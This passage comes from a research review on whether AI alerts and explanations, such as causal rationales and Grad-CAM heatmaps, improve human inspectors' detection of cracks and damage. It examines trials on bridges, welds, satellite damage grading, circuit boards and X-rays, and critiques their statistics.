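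The kinds of errors researchers plant also matter. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025), 46 people used an AI to help them distinguish between colds, influenza and dengue fever. When the AI's training data contained too many dengue cases, people became worse at judging when to rely on it. This is only indirect evidence about planted errors, because the researchers skewed the AI's training rather than the choice of test cases. Still, if a trial planted mostly false alarms, inspectors would probably learn to dismiss the AI's flags, including some that marked real cracks.

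Researchers can correct part of the distortion afterwards by reweighting the results to match the AI's error rate in the field, and this can reverse which group comes out more accurate. In the invented experiment, inspectors without explanations overruled 50 percent of wrong recommendations and 10 percent of right ones, while inspectors with explanations overruled 20 percent and 2.5 percent. With an AI that is right 80 percent of the time, both groups are 82 percent accurate. If the AI were right 98 percent of the time and the inspectors behaved the same way, their accuracy would be 89 percent without explanations and 96 percent with them. If planted errors lowered the AI's accuracy to 60 percent, the inspectors' accuracy would be 74 percent without explanations and 66.5 percent with them.

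But reweighting assumes that inspectors behave the same way at every error rate, which is in doubt. Researchers can test this by giving a separate group of inspectors a long run of photographs with AI errors at the realistic rate. Each inspector will see only a handful of wrong recommendations, too few to judge the explanations by, but researchers can pool the responses to check whether people still overrule the AI as often as they did in the main trial.

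## How does AI advice without reasons change an inspection?

Suppose an inspector is working along a girder with a tablet, and the software draws a box around one weld, with no heatmap or written rationale. The box is an *alert*, a recommendation to treat that spot as possibly damaged. It changes where the inspector looks and for how long, and any effect of an explanation is in addition to this.

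### From searching to checking

Without software, some inspectors search along the welds and others go to the places where they expect fatigue cracks, but all of them have to decide how long to look at each spot. An alert interrupts this search by drawing a box around a possible crack. The inspector zooms in or moves closer to decide whether one particular dark line is a crack, which is a much narrower question than whether there is a crack anywhere on the girder. The inspector then goes back to the other welds knowing that the software has examined them too and marked nothing.

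Even without reasons, the AI's flags can help an inspector decide where to spend time. The invented AI in the previous section flags 75 percent of cracked welds and about 17 percent of sound ones. On a bridge with 1,000 welds, 10 of them cracked, it would flag about 172 welds, including seven or eight of the cracked ones. The other 828 would contain two or three cracks, or about 1 in 330, compared with 1 in 100 for the whole bridge. Giving the unflagged welds a quicker look is a sensible use of limited time, but it makes the inspector less likely to find the cracks among them.

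Overall detection rates can rise even when inspectors search unmarked steel less carefully. Suppose a structure has 100 cracks and inspectors working alone find 65, the same share as in the Purdue test. The AI flags 75 of the cracks, and inspectors confirm 70 of those. If they search the unmarked steel as carefully as before, they might find 16 of the other 25 cracks, for a total of 86. If they stop searching it, the total is 70, which is still more than they found without AI, even though they now miss every crack that the AI misses. A trial therefore has to count flagged and unflagged cracks separately to detect this loss.

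A false alert is easier to correct than a missed defect. If the AI draws a box around a water stain, the inspector knows where to check, and a closer look is often enough to rule out a defect, though checking takes time and leaves the inspector somewhat less patient with later boxes. If the AI misses a crack, the inspector has to find it unprompted. A heatmap may show that the AI reacted to the stain, but if the software shows heatmaps only with alerts, the inspector won't get one for a cracked weld that the AI missed.

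### Alerts on simulated bridges and mock walls

*Augmented Reality for Infrastructure Inspection with Semi-autonomous Aerial Systems* (Van Dam, Krasner and Gabbard, 2020) tested alerts without explanations on a virtual bridge. Its 28 participants wore virtual-reality headsets, moved around the bridge as a drone would, and looked for targets on its surface. In some trials the display marked targets with a full box, the corners of a box or an outline, and in others it marked nothing. The marking was often wrong, with 60 percent hits, 20 percent false alarms and 20 percent misses, so the display marked three in four real targets, and one in four marks was a false alarm.

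Participants scored significantly more hits with the full box and with the corners than with no marks. The gain with the outline was not quite significant (p = 0.074). Participants also missed fewer targets on average with each kind of mark, but none of these differences was significant, and false alarms hardly changed. The hit and miss results are puzzling together, because if every trial had the same number of targets, each extra hit would mean one fewer miss. Target visibility had a clearer effect, with significant differences in hits and misses between all three levels. Van Dam and colleagues also report more trust in the outline than in no mark, but the printed p-value is 0.30, so either the value is a misprint or the difference is not significant.

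The totals for each trial combine targets that the display marked with targets it missed, so they can't show whether people neglected the unmarked ones. Van Dam and colleagues leave the effect of a mark on nearby unmarked targets to future work.

A more recent experiment, with far fewer people, found a larger gain. In *An Exploratory Study on Crack Detection in Concrete through Human-Robot Collaboration* (Kim, Ruan and colleagues, 2025), six participants steered a small wheeled robot around an enclosure hung with printed pictures of cracked and uncracked concrete. Each made two three-minute runs, one with a plain video feed and one in which software drew green boxes around suspected cracks. Half started with the boxes, and the pictures changed places between runs. Mean accuracy was 60 percent without the boxes and 90 percent with them, and every participant did better with them. Kim and colleagues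 ran no significance test, but if the boxes made no difference, all six would change in the same direction only about 3 percent of the time.

Participants also found the work less mentally demanding, with their average rating falling from 7.8 to 3.2 on a ten-point scale. Frustration barely changed (5.0 to 4.8), and they complained about false alerts and a lag in the display. The boxes came with a confidence score but no reasons, so this is still close to a test of recommendations without explanations.

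The accuracy figure is less informative than it looks because participants reported only the total number of cracks at the end of each run. Someone who missed two cracks and counted two stains as cracks would still report the right total. The pictures also hung in an arena small enough for anyone to cover in three minutes, so the boxes had little chance to draw attention away from the rest of the structure.

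Dalilian and Nembhard (2024), in *Cognitive and behavioral markers for human detection error in AI-assisted bridge inspection*, studied attention more directly by recording biometric and behavioural data while people carried out a simulated drone inspection of a bridge, with either an AI that was 80 percent accurate or no AI. Vigilance, the intensity of mental processing, gaze patterns and the efficiency of visual scanning were all related to performance. Dalilian and Nembhard describe the patterns associated with a higher chance of missing critical information in each condition. An inspector who has learned to search well without AI may therefore need different habits with it. These associations don't show how much the AI helped or harmed performance.

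It is also unclear from the 80 percent accuracy figure whether people dealt mostly with misses or false alarms. An inspector could safely skip the unmarked areas if the AI's only errors were false alarms, but not if it missed cracks.

Dalilian's doctoral thesis, *Empirical investigation of biometric and behavioral indicators of human performance* (Dalilian, 2024), also proposes a remedy. She trained neural networks on brain recordings, eye movements and drone-controller inputs to predict when an inspector would fail to detect a crack. A warning based on these predictions would be about the inspector's attention instead of the bridge. Even if the predictions are accurate, the warnings might not lead people to find more cracks.

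In a 2025 dissertation at Clemson University, Snowil Lopes had people work with a system of two inspection drones, each with its own AI for finding defects, and varied how reliable the AI was. As the system became less reliable, people trusted it less. They also made more errors in two of the studies, but a third found no significant effect on errors. The increase is hard to interpret, since someone who accepted every recommendation would make more errors with a less reliable AI without changing their behaviour.

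*Building Safer Drone Operations* (Ley and Carnaroli, 2026) uses the dissertation to argue that monitoring automated drones is tiring, and warns that people who monitor for long periods catch fewer anomalies. Lopes found that fatigue lowered trust and raised workload, but none of the studies found significantly more errors among fatigued operators than among rested ones.

### What happens when the software is wrong

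The most detailed evidence on wrong advice given without reasons comes from *non-destructive testing*, in which inspectors look for flaws in a part without damaging it, for instance with ultrasound or electric currents. In *Human Factors in Non-Destructive Testing (NDT)*, Bertović (2016) gave trainees scans of seven welds with 36 flaws, recorded for research on the disposal of spent nuclear fuel. Each trainee also received a list of flaws with their positions and sizes, supposedly produced by software, and had to check it against the scans. Bertović had put seven errors in the list: three missed flaws, two wrong sizes and two false alarms. She analysed the results of 68 trainees.

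All of them accepted at least one error, and on average they accepted more than half: 1.75 of the three misses, 0.97 of the two wrong sizes and 1.07 of the two false alarms. They accepted misses only slightly more often than false alarms (58 against 54 percent), even though a missed flaw isn't on the list to be checked. One likely reason the gap is so small is that seven scans are quick to look over in full, whereas a bridge has far more unmarked surface.

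Screen recordings of 44 trainees showed that only 57 percent had zoomed in on all 36 flaws, and 39 percent had measured them all, although the instructions required it. Those who accepted two or three of the misses had zoomed in on significantly fewer flaws than those who accepted one or none. This fits two related ideas from research on automation, *complacency* (checking an automated system too little because it seems to be working) and *automation bias* (using its output as a substitute for looking at the evidence). But careless people would check less and miss more even without software. Bertović had no group that worked without the list, so her results don't show how many of the three flaws the trainees would have missed anyway.

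Bertović left that group out because earlier research had already made the comparison, most relevantly in medical imaging. In a 2004 study of breast-cancer screening that she describes, experienced readers judged 60 mammograms, half of which showed cancer. Software marked 10 of the cancers correctly, put its marks in the wrong place on 11 and left 9 unmarked. Readers who used the software detected fewer of the wrongly marked and unmarked cancers than readers who worked without it. However, the two groups of readers came from separate studies, and cancer was far more common in the images than in ordinary screening. Bertović also summarises a 1999 flight simulation with people who were not pilots, in which the detection rate was 97 percent without an automated aid and 59 percent with one. Bridge inspection differs from both tasks. For example, a bridge inspector can overlook a weld by never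 walking up to it, whereas a mammogram reader sees the whole image at once.

Bertović cites work from 2012 that distinguishes three ways people accept false alerts. They may not finish checking, they may see contrary evidence and discount it, or they may look at the evidence without taking it in. An explanation could plausibly help inspectors who discount what they see, because they could compare the AI's stated reason with the steel, but it is less likely to help those who never open the close-up.

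Half of Bertović's trainees read that the software's results were "almost always correct" and half that they were "not always correct", but the two groups rated its performance about the same. Their own experience seems to have mattered more. Trainees who caught their first error among the first seven flaws accepted an average of 2.9 of the software's seven errors, compared with 4.1 among those who caught one later. Part of this gap may be because sharper trainees catch errors sooner. Still, users of good inspection software would rarely see an error that early.

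The trainees also rejected correct advice, and about 71 percent changed at least one correct size on the list. They raised the detection rate from the software's 91 percent to 94 percent, but lowered the share of correct sizes from 94 percent to 86 percent. Bertović thinks many of the changed sizes came from trainees misapplying the measuring rule, not from distrust. Either way, the value of having a person check the software depended on whether the person or the software was better at that particular judgement.

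*Supplemental Data Collection and Processing for Bridge Safety Inspections* (Sarlo, Gabbard and colleagues, 2025) describes a headset application, built for the Virginia Department of Transportation, that measures cracks in concrete with varying amounts of automation. More automation saved time but tended to make measurements less accurate. The best overall results came when the software labelled the defect and the inspector could refine the label. Human corrections were useful here, whereas Bertović's trainees did harm by correcting an accurate list. Neither result depended on the software giving a reason.

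### A proposal to let the software direct attention

Murata, Koizumi and colleagues (2026), in *Bridge Inspection Support Framework Incorporating Human Reliability*, propose deliberately shifting inspectors from searching to checking. In their framework for Japanese bridge decks, an AI marks possible cracks on photographs. Inspectors use the marks to decide where to concentrate, then examine and measure the concrete themselves. Murata and colleagues argue that people tend to overlook things when they search large surfaces for hours, while a cautious model tends to raise false alarms, which an inspector can dismiss after a second look. They therefore trained the model to put much more weight on finding cracks than on avoiding false alarms.

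Murata and colleagues tested the model but not the inspectors. On six deck images, it marked between 53 and 70 percent of the crack pixels, allowing for a misplacement of 0.3 millimetres. Between 34 and 74 percent of the pixels it marked were cracks, and the lowest figure came from a deck with efflorescence. They report that the model rarely missed a continuous crack completely, and that gaps in a marked line still left enough for an inspector to follow. Checking for completely missed cracks is a reasonable way to judge a tool for directing attention, but the result rests partly on their own reading of the overlaid images. They also delete any marked patch smaller than 4 square millimetres to reduce clutter, which could remove the only trace of a very short crack.

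The framework's benefits for attention are so far only proposed. Murata and colleagues expect less automation bias because the AI only displays candidates and the inspector keeps the final judgement. Bertović's trainees also had the final judgement and were told to check everything, yet they accepted more than half of the errors. In the seminar talk *Human Factors in Non Destructive Testing*, Bertović (2025), of Germany's federal institute for materials research and testing (BAM), listed trust, the division of tasks between people and AI, responsibility and the loss of skills among the main challenges of bringing AI into the field. Giving the searching to software directly raises the concern about skills, because inspectors who mostly check marked cracks get less practice at finding unmarked ones.

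Murata and colleagues plan field evaluations with working inspectors. To test whether the framework makes inspections safer, the evaluations would have to include decks with known cracks that the model failed to mark, and compare how many of those cracks inspectors find with and without the model's marks.

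## Do explanations improve judgements of building and bridge damage?

As of October 2026, no published trial appears to have compared practising structural inspectors' decisions when given the same AI recommendations with and without an explanation. The closest experiment tested members of the public on satellite images of buildings hit by natural disasters. In *Evaluating the Impact of Human Explanation Strategies on Human-AI Visual Decision-Making*, Morrison, Shin and colleagues (2023) asked people to grade the damage to a building, then showed them a grade presented as an AI's and the reasons for it, and recorded how their answers changed at each step. One kind of explanation seemed to help people reject a wrong grade, but each kind came with a different building, so it is doubtful that the explanation made the difference.

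### How people justify a damage grade

Morrison and colleagues began by collecting explanations from people, to learn which reasons people find natural before anyone builds software to produce them. *Characterizing Human Explanation Strategies to Inform the Design of Explainable AI* (Shin, Holstein and colleagues, 2021) reports an earlier, first analysis of what is evidently the same data, since the number, average age and sex of the participants match exactly.

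The 60 participants came from Prolific, an online recruiting site. They spent about 13 minutes learning to sort buildings into four grades: no damage, minor damage, major damage and destroyed. Then they viewed ten pairs of satellite images, taken before and after a hurricane, flood, wildfire or earthquake. For each pair, they looked for the damaged building, graded it, drew on the images to mark their evidence and wrote down their reasons. They were told to convince other participants that the grade was right.

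Shin and colleagues sorted the answers into six strategies, four of which were common enough to test later:

- *Causal* explanations connect the damage to an event. The writer might point to floodwater around a house and infer that the house has suffered, or see a damaged roof and infer a hurricane.
- *Before-and-after* explanations point out what has changed between the two images.
- *Proportion* explanations refer to how much of the building is damaged, for example half the roof. Some writers argued for a lower grade because the building looked repairable.
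- *Count* explanations refer to how many buildings in the image are damaged, or how much of the surrounding area.

The two rarer strategies were to highlight only the damaged part of a building and to give reasons for being unsure, such as a shadow or a distorted image. Morrison and colleagues left both out of the second study because too few people had used them. This is unfortunate for anyone designing an inspection tool, since an inspector who reads that a shadow hides half the weld knows to be careful with the recommendation.

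The most common explanations compared the before and after images. Morrison and colleagues caution that the screen showed the two images side by side, which encourages comparison. The reasons people like to give may not help someone else decide, and Shin and colleagues did not settle whether they do.

### Five answers about one building

For the second study, Morrison and colleagues recruited 60 new people from Prolific and told them that the grades, marks and sentences from the first study came from an AI, although no AI was involved. This let the researchers choose which mistakes the supposed AI made and test explanations that no software could yet produce.

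Each participant judged four buildings. The AI graded three correctly and one incorrectly. Among the correctly graded buildings, its mark was in the right place on one, covered part of the right place on another, and was in the wrong place on the third. The researchers divided the participants into four groups of 15 and rotated the kinds of explanation, so that each group saw a different one with each kind of mistake.

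Participants answered five times about every building, with more information each time:

1. The before and after images, with no AI output.
2. The AI's damage grade.
3. Marks on the images.
4. A short note on each mark.
5. An overall explanation of the grade in sentences.

Each time, participants chose a grade and placed a pin on the damage. At stage 2 they had only the recommended grade, and at stage 5 they also had the full explanation. The change between those stages is therefore the experiment's closest measure of an explanation's effect.

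When the AI's grade was wrong, people who saw a causal explanation became more accurate between stages 2 and 5. Accuracy fell with the other three strategies, as people gave up correct grades to agree with the AI. The change with causal explanations differed significantly from the change with before-and-after (p = 0.008), proportion (p = 0.035) and count explanations (p = 0.001). Most of the gain came at stage 4, when the notes appeared. One participant started with the correct grade, switched to the AI's wrong one and then switched back after reading the notes. "[I] disagree with the reasoning," this person wrote, "but it convinced me that my initial assessment was correct."

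Morrison and colleagues suggest that people spot bad causal arguments more easily than other bad arguments because they are used to reasoning about causes. If so, a causal explanation could be useful to a bridge inspector, who can check its steps. Suppose software grades a beam as badly corroded and gives a leak in the joint above it as the cause. If the inspector looks at the joint and finds it dry, they have a reason to doubt the grade.

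Causal explanations did worst when the AI had the right grade but marked the wrong place. People moved their pins off the damaged building more than they did with before-and-after or proportion explanations (p = 0.019 for each), though not significantly more than with count explanations (p = 0.275). Their confidence also rose. The drop in accuracy came at stage 3, when they had seen the marks but none of the causal argument. Morrison and colleagues think people who argue from causes may tend to mark the cause, which draws attention away from the damage. On a bridge, a mark on the leaking joint could lead an inspector to record damage there when the steel loss is in the beam below.

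When the AI's grade was right, the kind of explanation did not significantly affect the change in people's grading accuracy after stage 2. The p-values were 0.511 with the correct location, 0.089 with a partly correct one and 0.456 with a wrong one. But the groups had only 15 people each. By the sample-size formula used earlier for trials with inspectors, comparing two groups of that size gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about 45 percentage points. Comparing each person's answers with their own earlier ones may help somewhat, but the study could still have missed a useful gain of 10 or 15 points.

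The published statistics also probably contain an error. When the AI's grade is right, agreeing with it is the same as being accurate, so tests of agreement and accuracy should give the same p-value. For buildings with the correct grade and location, the paper reports 0.511 for the change in accuracy after stage 2 but 0.005 for the change in agreement. The paper also gives 0.005 for the change from stage 1, so someone probably copied that value into the wrong table. For the change from stage 1, the value does mean that the groups differed in how much they gained from the AI's grade and explanation together. But that gain depends on how well people could already grade each building unaided, so the difference is weak evidence about the explanations.

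Before-and-after explanations had no significant effect on accuracy or reliance, even though they were the most popular with the people who wrote them. Participants could already see both images from stage 1, so an explanation that compared them added little. An inspector examining a weld on site usually doesn't have the last photograph of it to hand. Software that retrieved that photograph and pointed out a new dark line would provide evidence as well as a reason, which this experiment did not test.

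### An easy building for the causal explanation

Morrison and colleagues took their explanations from what people had written in the first study, and not every image had a suitable example of every strategy. As a result, most comparisons between strategies also compare different images. The table shows which image was used for each strategy in the two situations where causal explanations stood out.

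| Explanation | Image when the grade was wrong | Image when the grade was right but the mark was in the wrong place |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | Santa Rosa wildfire (one of the two easiest) | Hurricane Florence, image 22 |
| Before-and-after | Hurricane Florence, image 147 | Mexico earthquake (one of the two hardest) |
| Proportion | Midwest flooding, image 429 (one of the two hardest) | Midwest flooding, image 96 |
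| Count | Midwest flooding, image 76 | Hurricane Michael, image 530 |

The difficulty ratings come from the first study, where people graded the same images without AI. Accuracy was highest for the two wildfire images because the building in each had burnt to the ground. So the causal explanation accompanied a wrong grade for a house that almost anyone could see was destroyed, while the proportion explanation accompanied a wrong grade in a flood scene where nobody in the first study had correctly marked the damaged building. People are much more likely to return to the right answer if they initially had a good reason to believe it.

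The AI's marks also differed. It marked the right building with the causal explanation, though the grade was wrong, but marked the wrong place with the count explanation. By the later stages, 5 of the 15 people in the count group had adopted that location. Someone looking at the right building is more likely to notice that its grade is wrong, whatever the explanation says.

Because the images differed in difficulty, Morrison and colleagues analysed changes in accuracy instead of accuracy itself. This removes differences in the starting level, but accuracy can also recover more on an easy image. As an invented example, suppose that 14 of 15 people grade the burnt house correctly on their own (stage 1), 8 do so after seeing the AI's wrong grade (stage 2), and 13 do so after reading the explanation (stage 5). For another group with a harder image, suppose the numbers are 6, 6 and 4. Between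 stages 2 and 5, the first group gains five correct answers and the second loses two. Between stages 1 and 5, the first group loses one and the second loses two, so the groups barely differ.

The published results fit this pattern. The four strategies differed significantly in how accuracy changed between stages 2 and 5 (p = 0.001), but not between stages 1 and 5 (p = 0.67). The causal group therefore probably lost more correct answers than the others when the wrong grade first appeared, before anyone had seen an explanation, and so had more to regain. With so few people in each group, the result for stages 1 to 5 doesn't prove that the strategies were equal. But there is no good evidence that causal explanations of a wrong grade left people more accurate, relative to working alone, than other explanations did.

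Causal explanations did better at limiting agreement with the AI's wrong grades. After seeing the AI's output, people moved from their initial answers towards its wrong grade significantly less with the causal explanation than with the count explanation (p = 0.023). No other pair of strategies differed significantly on this measure. Agreement and accuracy can differ here because there were four grades, so a person could reject the AI's wrong grade and choose another wrong one.

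The timing of the recovery is also some evidence that the explanation had an effect. If people only needed another look at the burnt house, their accuracy should have started to recover at stage 3, when the marks appeared. Instead, it rose steeply at stage 4, when the notes appeared, so something in the notes probably made people reconsider. But these were one person's notes about one house, and the experiment can't show whether they worked because they were causal or because they were unconvincing.

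The finding about location is weaker. The before-and-after explanation went with the Mexico earthquake image, the other image in which nobody in the first study had marked the right building. If hardly anyone in the second study found it either, a misplaced mark could not have made their answers much worse, and the causal explanation would look harmful by comparison. People who saw the causal explanation left the right building more often, but it isn't clear that they moved to the AI's wrong location, because the strategies did not differ significantly in how often people did that (p = 0.836).

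Morrison and colleagues also list 32 overall comparisons of the four strategies in their appendix, covering different measures, stages and kinds of mistake. A strict correction for 32 tests lowers the usual significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.0016. The overall result for wrong grades is still significant at that threshold, but the one for location (p = 0.01) is not.

Two strategies did share an image in one case, where the AI's grade was right and its mark partly right. One group saw a causal explanation of Hurricane Florence image 22 and another saw a proportion explanation. In that case, the four strategies did not differ significantly in how accurately people graded or located the damage. They did differ in how far people moved to the AI's location, but the significant gap was between before-and-after and count explanations (p = 0.02), which came with different images. The causal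 and proportion explanations did not differ significantly (p = 0.90). Morrison and colleagues recommend that future work use all four explanations with every image, which would allow this kind of comparison in every case.

It would also need a recommendation-only group that saw the grade at stage 2 and then answered three more times with nothing new on the screen. Everyone in this experiment went on from the grade alone to the full explanation, so they had three more chances to study the image and change their minds. Being asked the same question again may itself suggest that the answer is wrong. This repetition doesn't bias the comparison between strategies, because it was the same for all of them, but it prevents us from telling how much any explanation added to the recommendation.

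### From satellite images to steel and concrete

Even a flawless result on these images would need to be tested again on structures. The participants had no professional experience of damage assessment and learned the grades in a short training session. According to *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, studies with crowdworkers give only a general picture of how people work with AI, and may not measure reliance properly when the task is complex. An engineer who knows how water gets into a bridge deck might reject a bad causal argument that a layperson would accept. But an engineer can also fill the gaps in a weak argument more easily, and so could come to believe it.

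People wrote the explanations to persuade, and mostly believed what they wrote. No AI was involved, so the explanations could not be faithful to an AI's reasons. The experiment therefore tests how people respond to plausible explanations of varying quality. Software that graded a beam wrongly because of a rust stain might produce a much more fluent argument for its grade than a Prolific participant who had misjudged a flood, and inspectors might find that argument harder to reject.

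The researchers also selected images that contained damage, so people could overestimate or underestimate it but never had to decide whether a scene was entirely sound. Most welds on a bridge are sound, so an inspection tool also has to be judged by the false alarms that people accept on sound structures, which this experiment couldn't measure. Its accuracy score treats all wrong grades alike, so calling a destroyed building undamaged counts the same as calling it heavily damaged, although an agency would weigh those errors very differently.

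Experts and image analysts assigned the reference grades, and they too looked at satellite images. That is reasonable for a rapid survey after a hurricane, when responders need to know which streets to visit. But satellite images can't establish whether a building is safe to enter, because a house with an intact roof may have a cracked column inside. A bridge inspector can usually touch the steel and has other ways to check a doubtful recommendation.

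Some of the strategies suit bridges better than others. A proportion explanation suits corrosion, where the share of the surface that has rusted can determine the grade, and it may have performed poorly in this experiment because of the flood image shown with it. A count explanation is a poor reason for grading one house, since the house next door may have been damaged less, but it can be more relevant to welds. If three welds of the same design on the same bridge have cracked, an inspector has good reason to examine the fourth closely.

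### What studies on bridges have measured

Research on bridges has addressed nearly this question but has not settled it. In *Evaluating Trust in AI-Assisted Bridge Inspection through VR*, a master's thesis at Virginia Tech, Pathak (2024) used virtual reality to simulate bridge maintenance with an AI assistant. Each participant worked under more than one condition, so Pathak could compare the same person across conditions. One aim was to find out whether giving the reasons for a recommendation helps people make better judgements during an inspection.

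Pathak set out to observe decisions as well as trust, but the thesis abstract gives no measure of whether the decisions were correct, no number of participants and no result for explanations. It shows that researchers have asked the question in a realistic setting, but it doesn't support either answer. Trust ratings alone would not show whether explanations improve decisions, and Pathak notes that too much trust could lead to overreliance and too little could make the AI's help useless.

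Other bridge experiments did not vary the explanation. Van Dam and colleagues compared ways of marking a target on a virtual bridge. *Immersive Bridge Inspection* compares manual inspection with a tool that combines simulated AI prompts and extended reality (virtual and augmented displays). People used the tool to find previously reported defects again and to detect new ones. Any improvement with the tool could come from the prompts or the display, and in either case it would not show whether explanations help.

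Most research on the explanations themselves has not measured their effect on inspectors' decisions. Samsami and Nassar (2026), in *Faithful but Not Plausible?*, complain that researchers in infrastructure inspection typically display a few heatmaps and declare them satisfactory. To measure the faithfulness of heatmaps for cracks in bridge decks, they blurred the parts of a photograph that the heatmap ranked as most important and recorded how quickly the model's confidence in a crack fell. They also restored those parts to a blurred photograph and recorded how quickly the confidence recovered. A civil engineer who did not know which method had produced each heatmap scored 71 of them from 1 to 3 by how well they captured the crack.

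The two kinds of evaluation sometimes gave very different results. One method, SHAP, estimates how much each pixel contributed to a model's output. Samsami and Nassar used it on two models, and its faithfulness score was the best of four methods on one and third on the other. But the engineer gave its scattered dots an average rating of 1.13, compared with 2.32 for the highest-rated method. An agency could therefore end up with heatmaps its inspectors can't read if it chose a method by faithfulness score, or with heatmaps that don't show what the model used if it chose by appearance.

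Neither score measures whether the heatmaps would have improved the engineer's decisions, because the engineer rated pictures rather than judging whether the concrete had cracked. Samsami and Nassar also generated heatmaps only for cracks that the model had correctly identified, so the engineer saw none for the models' errors. The three models missed between 35 and 44 percent of the cracked patches in the test set and raised false alarms on some sound ones. A heatmap may look just as sensible on a water stain as on a real crack, so researchers need to include false alarms like this to test whether heatmaps help inspectors reject them.

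Medical researchers have run the kind of comparison that is missing for structures. In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), 85 clinical participants reviewed X-rays with an AI's suggested findings, which were shown alone, with a heatmap, with a written rationale, or with both. Each participant worked in all four conditions, in random order. Bridge researchers could use almost the same design with photographs of welds whose true condition they had established with a more sensitive test. They could take the recommendations from real software, including its misses and false alarms.

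Samsami and Nassar plan to extend their study by recruiting several certified bridge inspectors, mainly to see how much they agree on which heatmaps are plausible. The study could become the first direct test of whether the explanation helps if those inspectors also decided whether each patch was cracked, with the heatmap on half the patches and only the model's answer on the rest.

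## Do heatmaps help inspectors catch the AI's mistakes?

Two experiments, one with circuit boards and one with chest X-rays, tested whether seeing a heatmap along with an AI's score helps people more than seeing the score alone. In both, everyone saw the same score, and about half also saw a heatmap. Heatmaps improved overall accuracy in both experiments, but they helped people catch the AI's mistakes only with the circuit boards. This may be partly because the two experiments' heatmaps were calculated differently.

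### How software turns a prediction into a heatmap

Many image classifiers are *convolutional neural networks*, which pass a photograph through layers of learned filters. The last of these layers produces a stack of *feature maps*, small grids of numbers that record how strongly each learned pattern appears in each part of the image. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, introduced a widely used way of working out which patterns raised the score for a label, and where. It has five steps:

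1. Run the photograph through the network. Record the feature maps A₁, A₂ and so on, and the score y for the label of interest, such as "crack".
2. For every cell of every feature map, calculate the *gradient*, which is how fast y would change if the number in that cell rose slightly.
3. Average the gradients over the Z cells of each map to get the map's weight: αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j)
4. Multiply each map by its weight, add the results and set negative values to zero, an operation called ReLU: L = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAₖ)
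5. Stretch the grid L to the size of the photograph and colour it.

Suppose a network has two feature maps, each a two-by-two grid. One responds to thin dark lines and has the values 0 and 4 in its top row and 0 and 3 in its bottom row. The other responds to broad stains and has 5 and 0 in its top row and 1 and 0 in its bottom row. If the weights for "crack" are 0.5 for lines and −0.2 for stains, the weighted sums are −1 and 2 in the top row and −0.2 and 1.5 in the bottom row. ReLU sets the negative sums in the left column to zero, so the heatmap marks the line on the right and leaves out the stain. If the weights were swapped, the heatmap would mark the stain instead, and an inspector would have good reason to doubt the label "crack".

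The heatmap is coarse because the feature maps behind it are coarse. Two of the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues discuss have feature maps of 14 by 14 cells, so in a photograph showing a metre-wide area of concrete, each cell is about 7 centimetres wide and a hairline crack appears as a broad smear. ReLU also removes the evidence against the label, so the inspector sees only the evidence for it.

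Grad-CAM can produce a heatmap for any label, including one the network rejected. Software could therefore show inspectors the "crack" heatmap for a weld the network passed as sound, which might help them spot a crack it missed. But if the software scales every heatmap to full brightness, weak evidence of a crack would look as bright as strong evidence.

*Perturbation methods* change the photograph and record how the score changes. The simplest, *occlusion*, covers one patch with a grey square, runs the network again and repeats this across the image. The map is brightest where covering a patch lowers the score most. A map with 14 by 14 positions takes 196 runs, whereas Grad-CAM needs one run forward and part of one backward. Occlusion is slower, but it measures the effect of removing a patch, which Grad-CAM only estimates from the effect of tiny changes. The edge of a grey square may itself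 resemble a crack, though, and if a photograph shows two cracks, covering either one may barely lower the score.

### Circuit boards at a Siemens factory

Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues ran the circuit-board experiment in 2021 at a Siemens factory in Zug, Switzerland (*Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, 2024). Each worker had 35 minutes to approve or reject 200 photographed boards, 28 of them defective, with a picture of a faultless board for comparison. The AI gave each board a quality score from 0 to 100. Workers knew that a score below 90 suggested a defect and that the AI could be wrong. The researchers analysed 9,600 judgements by 48 workers, of whom 22 saw only the score and 26 also saw a heatmap.

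In the second experiment, in 2024, 113 American radiologists each judged whether 50 chest X-rays showed a lung lesion, making 5,650 judgements in total. Seven of each radiologist's 50 X-rays showed at least one lesion. 61 radiologists saw only the score, and 52 also saw a heatmap. The table gives the averages for both experiments. The last two rows are calculated from the published percentages and the number of AI errors.

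| | Boards, score only | Boards, score and heatmap | X-rays, score only | X-rays, score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Correct AI predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong AI predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |
| Errors per person from rejecting correct predictions | 12.7 | 2.7 | 12.4 | 8.1 |
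| Errors per person from accepting wrong predictions | 0.7 | 0.2 | 2.1 | 2.5 |

Heatmaps raised the workers' balanced accuracy by 7.7 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 3.3 to 12.0). The AI alone reached 95.6 percent. Workers who saw only the AI's score would have done better by accepting every prediction, but 19 of the 26 workers with heatmaps beat the AI. Heatmaps did not slow the workers down, as both groups took about five seconds a board.

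The workers with heatmaps also caught more of the AI's mistakes, but this accounts for very little of the gain. They made 10.5 fewer errors per worker than the score-only group, and 10 of those came from rejecting fewer correct predictions. The AI was wrong on only 5 of the 200 boards, with three false alarms and two misses. Going by the published percentages, the score-only group accepted 15 of 110 wrong predictions and the heatmap group accepted 4 of 130. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.007), but every worker judged the same five boards, so it could depend on something particular to those boards.

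In some of those rejections, workers missed a defect that the AI had flagged. Workers who saw only the score approved about five defective boards each. On average, the AI had also passed at most 0.7 of these, so it had correctly given the other four or more a low score. The workers presumably looked for the fault, didn't find it and approved the board. They also rejected about eight sound boards each, compared with fewer than one in the heatmap group. The AI had passed nearly all of those eight. A heatmap can help with both errors because it shows where to look on a flagged board and stays blue where nothing differs from a good one.

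The result is reasonably robust to which participants are included. Five of the six workers who ran out of time were in the score-only group, so excluding them could have skewed the comparison, but Senoner and colleagues still found a gain of 8.1 points with all 56 participants included. The gain in defects found is slightly less robust. It falls from 11.0 to 8.6 points and is no longer statistically significant under one combination of exclusions that leaves an unusually poor performer in the heatmap group.

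The workers' questionnaire answers barely reflect the change in their decisions. When workers were asked whether the AI gave clear explanations for its outputs, those who had heatmaps gave an average rating of 5.04 out of 7, compared with 4.59 for those who saw only a number.

### Radiologists accepted more of the AI's mistakes

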